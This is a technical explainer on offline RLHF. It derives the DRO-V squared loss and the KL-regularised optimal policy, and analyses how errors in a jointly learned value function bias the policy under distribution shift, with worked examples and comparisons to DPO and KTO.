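# Instability of jointly learned value functions in offline RLHF when the data and the policy differ

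## Offline RLHF and the loss that trains policy and value together

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a trained language model so that people rate its responses more highly. In the usual online form, the model writes new responses during training, a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Offline RLHF instead trains on a fixed set of prompts, responses and human feedback, where the responses come from an earlier model or a mixture of models. Its appeal is largely practical, because sampling from a large model during training is slow, and *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also calls the online procedure "quite unstable in practice".

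Some offline methods train a policy and a value function together on that fixed dataset. The policy is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The value function is a network that takes a prompt and returns a number, roughly the reward available for that prompt. Other designs, such as the one in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025), train the value model first and then freeze it. When the two train together, each one's update depends on the other's current output. Errors in the value function can then bias the policy, and the two sets of parameters can interfere with each other. A gap between the data and the policy makes both problems worse. The algebra can show that these effects are possible, but not how large they are in real training runs.

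*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Direct Reward Optimisation with a value function (DRO-V). The algebra is simplest in this method, whose loss is a single squared term.

### Thumbs-up logs and three distributions

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to get limescale out of a kettle, the assistant suggests vinegar, and the user taps thumbs-up. The log now contains a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a score $r$, with $r=1$ for thumbs-up and, say, $r=0$ for thumbs-down. Such records are single-trajectory data. The more familiar preference data contain two responses to each prompt and a label for the preferred one.

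Richemond and colleagues give two reasons to learn from single scored responses rather than from comparisons. Paid raters usually produce comparisons, while ordinary users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in much larger numbers. Comparisons should also become more expensive as models improve, because two strong responses are harder to tell apart. The second reason is partly a forecast, but the first is enough to justify learning from single responses.

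For any given prompt there are three probability distributions over responses to keep apart:

- The data distribution, $\mu$, is where the logged responses came from. For the chat assistant it is a blend of whichever model versions were live while the log was filling up, and often nobody can reconstruct it.
- The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the frozen starting model, typically one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Training penalises departures from it.
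- The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. It normally starts as a copy of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and moves away.

"Distribution shift" below means the difference between $\mu$ and $\pi_\theta$. Part of it can exist before training starts, because the log may come from models unlike $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and part of it grows as $\pi_\theta$ changes. In the simplest case, $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), for example, describes offline data as samples from a "behavior policy", which could be the supervised fine-tuned model. Public datasets rarely meet this condition. When the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) first fits $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the preferred responses so that it at least resembles the data.

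### The best policy under a KL penalty

The standard RLHF objective rewards high scores and charges for distance from the reference policy. For one prompt it is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The temperature $\tau>0$ sets the weight of the penalty. (The DPO and KTO papers write $\beta$ for it.)

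This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation in Rafailov and colleagues takes only a few lines. First put both terms under one average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big].$$

Take out a factor $-\tau$ and write the reward as a logarithm, $r/\tau=\log e^{r/\tau}$:

$$J(\pi)=-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}\Big].$$

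This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over responses. Its sum is the partition function,

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

which is also the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over responses from the reference policy. Dividing the denominator by $Z(x)$ turns it into a proper distribution, and compensating for the division leaves a constant outside:

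$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)},\qquad J(\pi)=\tau\log Z(x)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimal policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

The constant left over is the soft value, $V^*(x)=\tau\log Z(x)$. Subtracting it from the reward makes the optimal policy's probabilities sum to one. It is also the maximum of the objective on prompt $x$, since $J(\pi^*)=V^*(x)$.

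Suppose $\tau=1$ and there are two prompts whose responses earn either a thumbs-up ($r=1$) or a thumbs-down ($r=0$). The reference policy's responses earn a thumbs-up 90% of the time on the easy prompt and 10% of the time on the hard one.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| $Z$ | 2.546 | 1.172 |
| $V^*$ | 0.935 | 0.159 |
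| $r-V^*$ after a thumbs-up | 0.065 | 0.841 |
| $r-V^*$ after a thumbs-down | −0.935 | −0.159 |
| Thumbs-up probability under $\pi^*$ | 0.961 | 0.232 |

The same thumbs-up has a very different effect on the two prompts, entirely because their values of $V^*$ differ. On the easy prompt, a thumbs-up is largely expected, so the optimal policy raises the response's probability by a factor of only 1.07. On the hard prompt, the factor is 2.32.

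The soft value is slightly above the reference policy's average reward in both columns. Lowering $\tau$ moves it towards the highest available reward. For the hard prompt, $V^*$ rises from 0.159 to about 0.77 at $\tau=0.1$, and falls towards the average reward of 0.10 when $\tau$ is very large.

Computing $V^*$ directly is infeasible for a language model because the sum in $Z$ runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. In offline training, an estimate from fresh samples of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would also need scores for responses that nobody has judged. An offline method can instead eliminate $V^*$ from the loss, make an assumption about it, or learn it.

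### Two responses cancel the constant, one does not

For any policy $\pi$, write $\ell_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\pi(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, which measures how far $\pi$ has raised or lowered the probability of a response, and write $\ell^*$ for the log-ratio of the optimal policy. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\tau\,\ell^*(x,y)+V^*(x).$$

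The useful feature of this equation is that it holds for each response separately, whoever wrote it. $V^*$ carries no $y$, so it is the same number for every response to the prompt. Subtract the equation for one response $y_l$ from the equation for another, $y_w$, and it disappears:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\tau\,\big[\ell^*(x,y_w)-\ell^*(x,y_l)\big].$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this subtraction. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Because this probability depends only on the reward difference, Rafailov and colleagues could replace that difference with the right-hand side above, substitute $\pi_\theta$ for $\pi^*$, and fit the policy to preference labels by maximum likelihood, without a value function. IPO, a 2023 variant, applies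 a different loss to the same difference of log-ratios. In Richemond and colleagues' formulation, where $z$ is the scaled difference, DPO minimises $\log(1+e^{-z})$ and IPO minimises $(z-1)^2$.

Losing the constant does not harm these methods. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. For example, if users who ask about tax score every answer lower by the same amount, pairwise training gives the same result.

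With one scored response per prompt, there is no second reward on the same prompt to subtract. A grumpy user's thumbs-down is recorded as a low $r$, and the only way to tell a bad answer from a harshly scored prompt is to know $V^*(x)$. Adding $f(x)$ to all rewards on a prompt adds exactly $f(x)$ to $V^*(x)$, so a value function would fully account for the user's harshness if it were correct for every prompt.

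Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), the main earlier method for unpaired feedback, does not learn a value function. It sorts responses into desirable and undesirable, subtracts a reference point $z_0$ from the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, and passes the result through a sigmoid. Ethayarajh and colleagues define $z_0$ as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. In practice they estimate it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same small batch, averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and setting the average to zero if it is negative. Every example in the batch gets the same $z_0$, and no gradient flows through it. They report that removing $z_0$ lowered scores by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard (a reasoning benchmark) and 4.0 on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), so a reference point helps even when the whole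 batch shares it.

Richemond and colleagues describe KTO as assuming a constant partition function for all prompts in the batch. This is their interpretation; the KTO paper motivates $z_0$ by the psychology of gains and losses and does not present it as an estimate of $Z$. The criticism still seems fair, because Ethayarajh and colleagues write the optimal log-ratio as the reward minus a term in $\log Z(x)$, which varies by prompt, and subtracting one number from a whole batch does not remove that variation.

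The two made-up prompts show why a single constant doesn't work in the optimality equation. If the constant is the midpoint of the two soft values, 0.547, then each thumbs-up response to the easy prompt must have $e^{1-0.547}\approx1.57$ times its probability under the reference policy. Those responses have a total probability of 0.9 under the reference policy, so they would need a total of 1.42. No policy can satisfy that, so training has to settle for a compromise.

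### The DRO loss, its optimum and its gradients

DRO takes the remaining option and learns the constant. Move everything in the optimality equation to one side, square it, and average over the logged data:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,V)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\mu}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-V(x)-\tau\,\ell_\pi(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

The prompts come from the dataset and the responses from $\mu$, and $\ell_\pi$ is the log-ratio of $\pi$ to the reference policy, as before. The residual $e(x,y)$ is the quantity inside the square. Training uses no reward model and no samples from the policy. DRO is the general framework, and DRO-V is the version with a separate value network.

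Richemond and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the pair $(\pi^*,V^*)$ is always a global minimum of the loss. It is the only one if $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same responses on every prompt.

The proof is short. The loss is an average of squares, so it cannot go below zero, and it equals zero at $(\pi^*,V^*)$ because the optimality equation holds there for every response. Now suppose some other pair $(\tilde\pi,\tilde V)$ also reaches zero. Its residual must vanish on every response that $\mu$ can produce, which by assumption is every response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce. Solving for the policy gives

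$$\tilde\pi(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{\tilde V(x)/\tau}}.$$

Probabilities sum to one, and that forces $e^{\tilde V(x)/\tau}=Z(x)$. Hence $\tilde V=V^*$ and $\tilde\pi=\pi^*$.

Normalisation does all the work in that last step. No term in the loss compares $V$ with $V^*$. What rules out a wrong value is that the matching policy would have probabilities summing to something other than one, and one can only see this by checking all the responses. (What follows when the supports differ is a matter of its own; a log with a single answer to the kettle question covers very little of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$'s support there.)

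The proof also treats $r$ as a fixed function of prompt and response, but two users may give the same response different thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The proof extends easily to this case. With a squared loss, random variation in the score only adds a constant, half the score's average variance, to the loss computed with the mean score in place of $r$. The minimum is no longer zero, but it is still at the optimal policy for the mean score.

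Richemond and colleagues conclude from the theorem that although $\pi^*$ and $V^*$ depend on each other through $Z$, training need not enforce the connection: "We can optimize $\pi$ and $V$ independently and end up finding the optimum." The theorem supports this in the sense that the policy and the value function can have separate parameters, with no constraint tying them together, while the loss is minimised over both. It doesn't guarantee a correct policy when the value is wrong. Theorem 1 locates the minimum over all possible functions with the full data distribution available, but doesn't cover the path gradient descent takes or where the policy ends up if the value stops short of its optimum. The same paper also bounds the policy error that a wrong fixed value causes.

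The gradients make the dependence visible. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy network, $\ell_\theta$ for its log-ratio, and $V_\varphi$ for the value network, with parameters $\varphi$. Summing over $n$ records and differentiating the square gives

$$\nabla_\varphi\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^n e_i\,\nabla_\varphi V_\varphi(x_i),\qquad
\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\tau\sum_{i=1}^n e_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x_i),$$

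$$e_i=r_i-V_\varphi(x_i)-\tau\,\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i).$$

Both updates use the same residual, $e_i$. When a record's score is higher than the two networks jointly account for, $e_i$ is positive, and gradient descent raises both the value of the prompt and the probability of the response. Either change would shrink the residual, so a single record does not determine which one should change.

Richemond and colleagues write the policy gradient in a longer form that brings out its likeness to ordinary reinforcement learning:

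$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\tau\sum_{i=1}^n\Big((r_i-V_\varphi(x_i))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x_i)-\frac{\tau}{2}\nabla_\theta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x_i)}\Big)^2\Big).$$

The first part is a policy-gradient term, which raises the probability of responses whose reward exceeds the value. The second pulls the policy back towards the reference. If the responses came from $\pi_\theta$, the gradient of half the squared log-ratio would equal the gradient of the KL penalty in expectation. Because they come from $\mu$ instead, the two gradients differ. So the penalty DRO applies during training is not the one in its original objective, even though the optimum is the same when the theorem's condition holds.

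### DRO-V line by line

The algorithm is a plain loop.

1. Start with the logged triples $(x_i,y_i,r_i)$, a policy network, the frozen reference policy, a value network, a temperature $\tau$, a number of steps $K$, a batch size $B$ and an optimiser.
2. At each step, draw $B$ records uniformly from the log.
3. Compute the policy gradient on the batch and divide it by $\tau$, which leaves $-\frac1B\sum_i e_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x_i)$.
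4. Compute the value gradient on the same batch, $-\frac1B\sum_i e_i\nabla_\varphi V_\varphi(x_i)$.
5. Hand the first gradient to the optimiser to update $\theta$ and the second to update $\varphi$.
6. After $K$ steps, return the policy. The value network has no further use.

The division by $\tau$ in step 3 departs from plain descent on the loss. Richemond and colleagues found that it worked better and suspected that the loss is badly scaled between the two sets of parameters. The printed algorithm has a factor $\frac12$ in front of the squared log-ratio, whereas this division gives $\frac{\tau}{2}$. The two agree at $\tau=1$, the value used for the main results.

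In those experiments the policy and the value function were separate networks, a choice supported by the paper's ablations. Both were trained with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and batches of 32 records. Rewards were first rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 across the whole dataset, which removes an overall offset but keeps the differences between prompts that $V$ has to learn.

### Why this value is not an ordinary baseline

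Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning have long trained a policy, the actor, alongside a value estimate, the critic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual definition of a value function as the expected cumulative reward from a given state. Here the state is the prompt, so the critic estimates the current policy's average reward on that prompt. Subtracting this estimate from the reward as a baseline makes the policy gradient less noisy.

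On fresh samples a bad baseline is an inefficiency and no worse. The reason is a property of the score function, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, whose average over the policy's own responses is zero:

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Multiplying by any $V(x)$ keeps the average at zero, so subtracting even a very inaccurate $V(x)$ from the reward does not change the expected update.

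DRO averages over $\mu$ instead, so the weights in the sum are $\mu(y|x)$ and the first equality fails. $V(x)$ then contributes to the expected update and helps determine the learned policy, whereas practitioners are used to a baseline that only reduces variance. Richemond and colleagues note that removing the value term, or replacing it with another function of the prompt, would bias the gradient.

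Unlike $V^*$, a critic's value also depends on the current policy and changes whenever the policy does. $V^*$ depends on the reward, the reference policy and $\tau$, so it stays fixed during training. For the hard prompt above, a critic's value would start near 0.10 and rise as the policy improved, while $V^*$ would remain 0.159. The value network's training target still changes, because the log-ratio in its gradient comes from the current $\pi_\theta$.

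The idea of fitting a policy and a soft value to one consistency equation is older than language-model alignment. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that take many actions in sequence, with a bonus for randomness (entropy) in place of the KL penalty. They showed that the optimal policy and the soft value satisfy

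$$V^*(s)-\gamma V^*(s')=r(s,a)-\tau\log\pi^*(a|s)$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$, where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. They also proved the converse, that any pair satisfying the equation everywhere is optimal. Their algorithm, path consistency learning, minimises the squared violation over both sets of parameters. Treat a complete response as one action with no next state, replace entropy with divergence from a reference policy, and the DRO loss comes out. The second replacement has its own precedent in Trust-PCL, a follow-up that the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as using relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence.

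Nachum and colleagues presented their method as a stable way to learn from old data. They noted that their critic, unlike an ordinary one, does not have to keep tracking the changing policy. Because their equation holds on any path, they could train on stored trajectories as well as new ones. But every iteration still included fresh trajectories from the current policy, which offline training does not have. Their 2017 evidence of stability therefore applies only partly to DRO-V.

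### The 2024 results against KTO

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO-V on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with scored responses. They trained two sizes of T5, Google's encoder–decoder language model: T5-L (770 million parameters) and T5-XL (3 billion). The reference policy for each size was an instruction-tuned checkpoint (SFT in the table). Another language model, PaLM 2, picked the better response in each pair. The table shows win rates for the first-named model, averaged over five sets of 1,000 test prompts, with standard deviations.

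| Comparison | T5-L (770M) | T5-XL (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against SFT | 78.9% ± 0.3 | 81.5% ± 1.0 |
| KTO against SFT | 67.5% ± 0.7 | 78.2% ± 0.7 |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% ± 1.0 | 57.5% ± 0.8 |

DRO-V did better at both model sizes, though by less at the larger one. The models are small by current standards, and the study was by its own account limited in tasks and scale, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They do show that training the policy and value networks jointly on a fixed log can work, since any instability the loss allows did not ruin these runs.

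The margin over KTO is harder to credit to the learned value. Richemond and colleagues gave DRO-V the numerical scores but had to convert them to binary labels for KTO, based on whether each score was above or below its batch's average. KTO therefore received less information per record, and a response's label could depend on which other records were in its batch. Richemond and colleagues did tune KTO's temperature, trying 0.1, 1 and 5 and using the best, while DRO-V ran at a default of 1. But they report no similar search over KTO's learning rate, which Ethayarajh and colleagues found to matter more than any other setting.

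For the question of stability, the larger gap is in what the experiments recorded. The quantitative results are all win rates, with no comparison of the learned $V$ with $V^*$ and no record of the value error during training. Checkpoints were saved every 2,000 steps, and only the one that did best against the SFT model was kept, so a run that deteriorated late in training would still appear in the table with its best result.

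## How an error in the value estimate biases the policy

The DRO-V experiments recorded win rates but not value errors, so they cannot show how a wrong value affects the policy. But if we assume the value estimate for a prompt is off by a known amount, we can use the gradient to find which direction the policy moves, and in a small example we can also calculate how far.

### The term a wrong value adds

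On fresh samples, a wrong baseline causes no bias as long as, given the prompt, it is independent of the response used in the update (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*). This is because the score function averages to zero over the policy's own responses. Choi, Ahn and colleagues compute their baseline by linear regression on the model's internal activations, which change with the response. To keep the baseline independent, they sample two responses to each prompt and predict the baseline for each from the activations of the other.

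Independence does not help with logged responses, where the average runs over $\mu$. To see the bias, write the learned value as $V(x)=V^*(x)+\delta(x)$, where $\delta$ is the value error, and put it into the policy gradient of the DRO loss. For one prompt,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r-V^*-\tau\ell_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]+\tau\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

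The first part is the gradient with the correct value, so the second part is the whole effect of the error. The second part also has a familiar form. In $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log\mu-\log\pi_\theta]$ only the last term depends on $\theta$, and therefore

$$\tau\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]=-\tau\delta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

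This last step, which Richemond and colleagues don't take, shows what kind of bias a wrong value causes. If the value is too low ($\delta<0$), gradient descent reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_\theta)$, as supervised fine-tuning on the logged responses would, so the policy imitates all the data, including thumbs-down responses. If the value is too high ($\delta>0$), descent increases the same divergence and pushes the policy away from all the data, including good responses. The KL gradient has weight $\tau|\delta|$ in the loss as written and $|\delta|$ in DRO-V, which divides its policy gradient by $\tau$.

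For a policy with one free logit per response, the component of the average score for response $y$ is $\mu(y|x)-\pi_\theta(y|x)$. Distribution shift therefore amplifies the effect of a given value error. The error acts most strongly on responses whose probabilities differ most between the data and the policy, and it has no effect on responses whose probabilities are equal.

Errors in the value estimate on different prompts do not cancel, even if they average to zero. Suppose the easy and hard prompts from the previous section, with soft values of 0.935 and 0.159, are both given the midpoint, 0.547. The value is then 0.388 too low on the easy prompt and 0.388 too high on the hard one. If the data come from the reference policy, minimising the DRO loss with this fixed value gives a thumbs-up probability of 0.95 on the easy prompt and 0.39 on the hard one, compared with optimal values of 0.96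 and 0.23. The policy gets more thumbs-ups than the optimal policy on the hard prompt because most of the logged responses were bad and it has moved away from them. This is still an error, because at this temperature the penalty for the extra divergence from the reference policy outweighs the gain in thumbs-ups, but an evaluation based only on ratings would show it as an improvement.

In one experiment, Richemond and colleagues trained DRO-V on the smaller T5 with a single value for the whole batch and compared it with the normal version, which has a separate value for each prompt. After 10,000 steps, the single-value version won 72.1% of comparisons with the SFT model, and the normal version won 76.6%. In a direct comparison between the two, the normal version won 54.9%. A shared value must be wrong on most prompts, so the moderate loss in quality is consistent with the algebra, but they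 did not measure the error in the values for either version.

### Two responses and one wrong value

A made-up example with two possible responses is small enough to solve completely. Response A has reward 1 and response B has reward 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\tau=1$. Then

$$V^*=\log\frac{e+1}{2}=0.620,\qquad \pi^*(A)=\frac{e}{e+1}=0.731.$$

The table shows the probability of A under the policy that minimises the DRO loss when the value is held fixed. It covers four datasets, which differ only in how often they contain A.

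| Fixed value | $\mu(A)=0.1$ | $\mu(A)=0.5$ | $\mu(A)=0.731$ | $\mu(A)=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (too low by 0.62) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 0.62 (correct) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1.24 (too high by 0.62) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

When the value estimate is correct, the data distribution does not affect the learned policy. When the estimate is too low, the policy always ends up between the optimum and the data, and when it is too high, the policy ends up on the far side of the optimum from the data.

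The bottom right cell shows the worst result. Nine out of ten logged responses are the good one, but because the value is inflated, the policy learns to prefer the bad one. It scores 0.437 on the KL-regularised objective, which is lower than the 0.5 the reference policy scores without any training. The optimal policy scores 0.620.

A low value estimate can do more harm than a high one. When the data are mostly bad, with $\mu(A)=0.1$, the low value lowers the objective by 0.082 and the high value by only 0.043. This is because a low value pushes the policy toward imitating the data, which is a more serious error when the data don't resemble the optimal policy.

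In the column with $\mu(A)=0.731$ the data come from the optimal policy itself, and neither error does any harm. The extra gradient term vanishes when $\pi_\theta=\mu$, and here that happens exactly at the optimum. This protection has a limit, though. Put $u=\log(\pi/\pi^*)$. When $\mu=\pi^*$, the loss close to the optimum is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12\,\tau(\tau-\delta)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[u^2].$$

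If the value is too high by more than $\tau$, the factor $\tau-\delta$ turns negative and the optimal policy becomes a local maximum of the loss. In the example, raising the fixed value to 1.82 is enough to cause this. The policy that minimizes the loss then gives A a probability of only 0.32, although every logged response came from the optimal policy.

### DRO's Proposition 1, term by term

Richemond and colleagues treat the same situation in general. Their Proposition 1 fixes an arbitrary value function $V$, lets $\pi_V$ be the policy that minimises the loss for it, and bounds the distance from $\pi_V$ to $\pi^*$. It uses the value that would fit a given policy best,

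$$V^{\pi}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(x,y)-\tau\,\ell_\pi(x,y)\big],$$

so that $V^{\pi}(x)-V(x)$ is simply the average residual on the prompt.

The proof minimises the loss under the constraint that the policy's probabilities sum to one. At the minimum, the quantity $\mu(y|x)\,e(x,y)/\pi_V(y|x)$ has to be the same for every response; otherwise moving a little probability from one response to another would lower the loss. Multiplying by $\pi_V$ and summing over responses identifies the common constant as the average residual. Hence

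$$e(x,y)=\frac{\pi_V(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\,\big(V^{\pi_V}(x)-V(x)\big).$$

With a wrong value, the policy cannot bring every residual to zero and still be a probability distribution. This equation shows where the leftover error goes. Responses that the policy favours but the data rarely contain carry most of it, because a large residual on a rare response adds little to the loss. Writing out the residual and exponentiating gives the form in the paper:

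$$\pi_V(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\tau\Big[r(x,y)-\tfrac{\pi_V(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\big(V^{\pi_V}(x)-V(x)\big)\Big]\Big).$$

An error in the value estimate has the same effect as a change to the rewards. If the ratio $\pi_V/\mu$ were the same for all responses, the change would be too, and normalisation would remove it.

The bound follows from this equation:

$$\Big|\log\frac{\pi_V(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}\Big|\;\le\;\frac2\tau\,\max_{y}\Big|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x)-V(x)\big)\Big(1-\frac{\pi_V(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\Big)\Big|.$$

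The left side is the error in the log-probability of a response. On the right, the factor $1/\tau$ makes the same value error more harmful at low temperatures. The factor of 2 appears because the proof bounds the average log error and the deviations from it separately.

The gap $V^{\pi_V}-V$ measures how far $V$ is from the best fit to the policy that $V$ itself produced. This can be much smaller than the value error, which is the distance from $V$ to $V^*$. The last factor, $1-\pi_V/\mu$, is zero where the policy and the data agree, and it cannot exceed 1 for responses that the data over-represent. For responses that the policy favours and the data seldom contain, it can be arbitrarily large in magnitude, and for responses missing from the data the bound is infinite.

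We can check the bound against the bottom right cell of the table, where the value is too high by 0.62 but the gap is only −0.24. The ratio factor for response B is $1-0.557/0.1=-4.57$, so the bound allows a log error of up to $2\times0.24\times4.57\approx2.2$, or a factor of about nine in probability. The largest actual log error is 0.73, a factor of about two, so the bound holds but is loose.

The proposition is also hard to use in practice. Both the gap and the ratio depend on $\pi_V$, which is unknown until training finishes, and the ratio also requires $\mu$, which is usually unknown for real logs. The proposition is more useful for showing which quantities matter.

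For small errors one can get an explicit answer in terms of $\delta$ itself. Richemond and colleagues do not give this formula, but it comes from expanding the condition above to first order around $\pi^*$ and requiring the probabilities to sum to one:

$$\log\frac{\pi_V(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}\approx\frac{\delta(x)}{\tau}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y|x)/\mu(y|x)}{1+\chi^2(\pi^*\|\mu)}-1\right],\qquad \chi^2(\pi^*\|\mu)=\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y|x)^2}{\mu(y|x)}-1.$$

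The $\chi^2$ divergence is zero when $\pi^*$ and $\mu$ agree and becomes very large when $\pi^*$ assigns high probability to something rare under $\mu$. With $\mu(A)=0.9$ and a value estimate that is 0.1 too high, the formula gives a probability of 0.703 for A, and the exact probability is 0.699.

When the $\chi^2$ divergence is large, the first term in the bracket is close to zero for every response that the data cover well, so these responses absorb the full value error and their log error is about $-\delta/\tau$. Their residuals are almost zero, so the training loss is low despite the error. Because the probabilities must still sum to one, the probability that these responses gain or lose comes from or goes to responses that barely appear in the data. This case seems more realistic for language models, whose datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

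### When the optimal policy stays put

A natural hope is that some other choice of baseline or weights would avoid the problem. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that there is little room for one. They consider all updates of the form

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\omega_\pi(y)\,\big(R_\pi(y)-b_\pi(x)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

Here $\omega_\pi$ is a weight on the whole response, $b_\pi$ is a baseline that depends only on the prompt, and $R_\pi$ is the reward, with or without the KL term $-\tau\ell_\pi$. Including the KL term and setting $\omega_\pi=1$ and $b_\pi=V$ gives the DRO-V policy update, up to a factor of $\tau$.

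Cao and colleagues call an update consistent if the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is a stationary point, meaning that the expected update is zero there. Consistency doesn't guarantee that training reaches $\pi^*$, because the update can point the wrong way everywhere else. But an inconsistent update moves the policy away from $\pi^*$ even if training starts there.

Their Proposition 1 (not to be confused with DRO's) gives necessary conditions:

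- Without KL regularisation, the weight at $\pi^*$ must be proportional to $\pi^*(y|x)/\mu(y|x)$ for every logged response whose reward differs from the baseline.
- With KL regularisation, either the weight is proportional to that same ratio on all logged responses, or the baseline at $\pi^*$ equals the soft value $V^*$.

The result assumes that the vocabulary is discrete, that each state contains all the text so far, that the chosen token determines the next state, and that the data contains only responses the reference policy could produce. Ordinary text generation meets these assumptions, but a conversation in which a user or a tool replies halfway through would not, because the reply adds randomness that the policy does not control.

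To prove this, let $M(y)$ be the product of a response's probability under $\mu$, its weight and its advantage (the reward term minus the baseline $b$). Stationarity at $\pi^*$ means that, at every prefix, the total $M$ of all continuations is divided among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities under $\pi^*$. Applying this at each token of a response, from first to last, shows that $M(y)$ is proportional to $\pi^*(y|x)$. With KL regularisation, the advantage at $\pi^*$ is $V^*-b$ for every response. Unless $b=V^*$, dividing $M(y)$ by $\mu(y|x)(V^*-b)$ shows that the weight is proportional to $\pi^*/\mu$.

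In DRO-V all the weights equal 1, so the optimum is preserved only if the value is correct or the data come from the optimal policy. The extra gradient term led to the same conclusion, but Cao and colleagues' result is more general. Adjusting the weights by some other rule doesn't preserve the optimum if the value is still wrong.

The importance weights that do work are products of one probability ratio per token in the response, so their variance typically grows exponentially with its length. If the policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the data distribution did, the weight is about 17,000. Cao and colleagues consider these weights impractical for language models.

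Practical methods often compromise on consistency. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* uses tapered importance weighting and reports stable learning on two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH) without KL regularisation, even when training is fully offline. Tapered weights need not be proportional to $\pi^*/\mu$, so a method can apparently be useful without being consistent. Consistency concerns the exact optimum of the stated objective, and a training run may improve on its starting point without ever coming close to that optimum.

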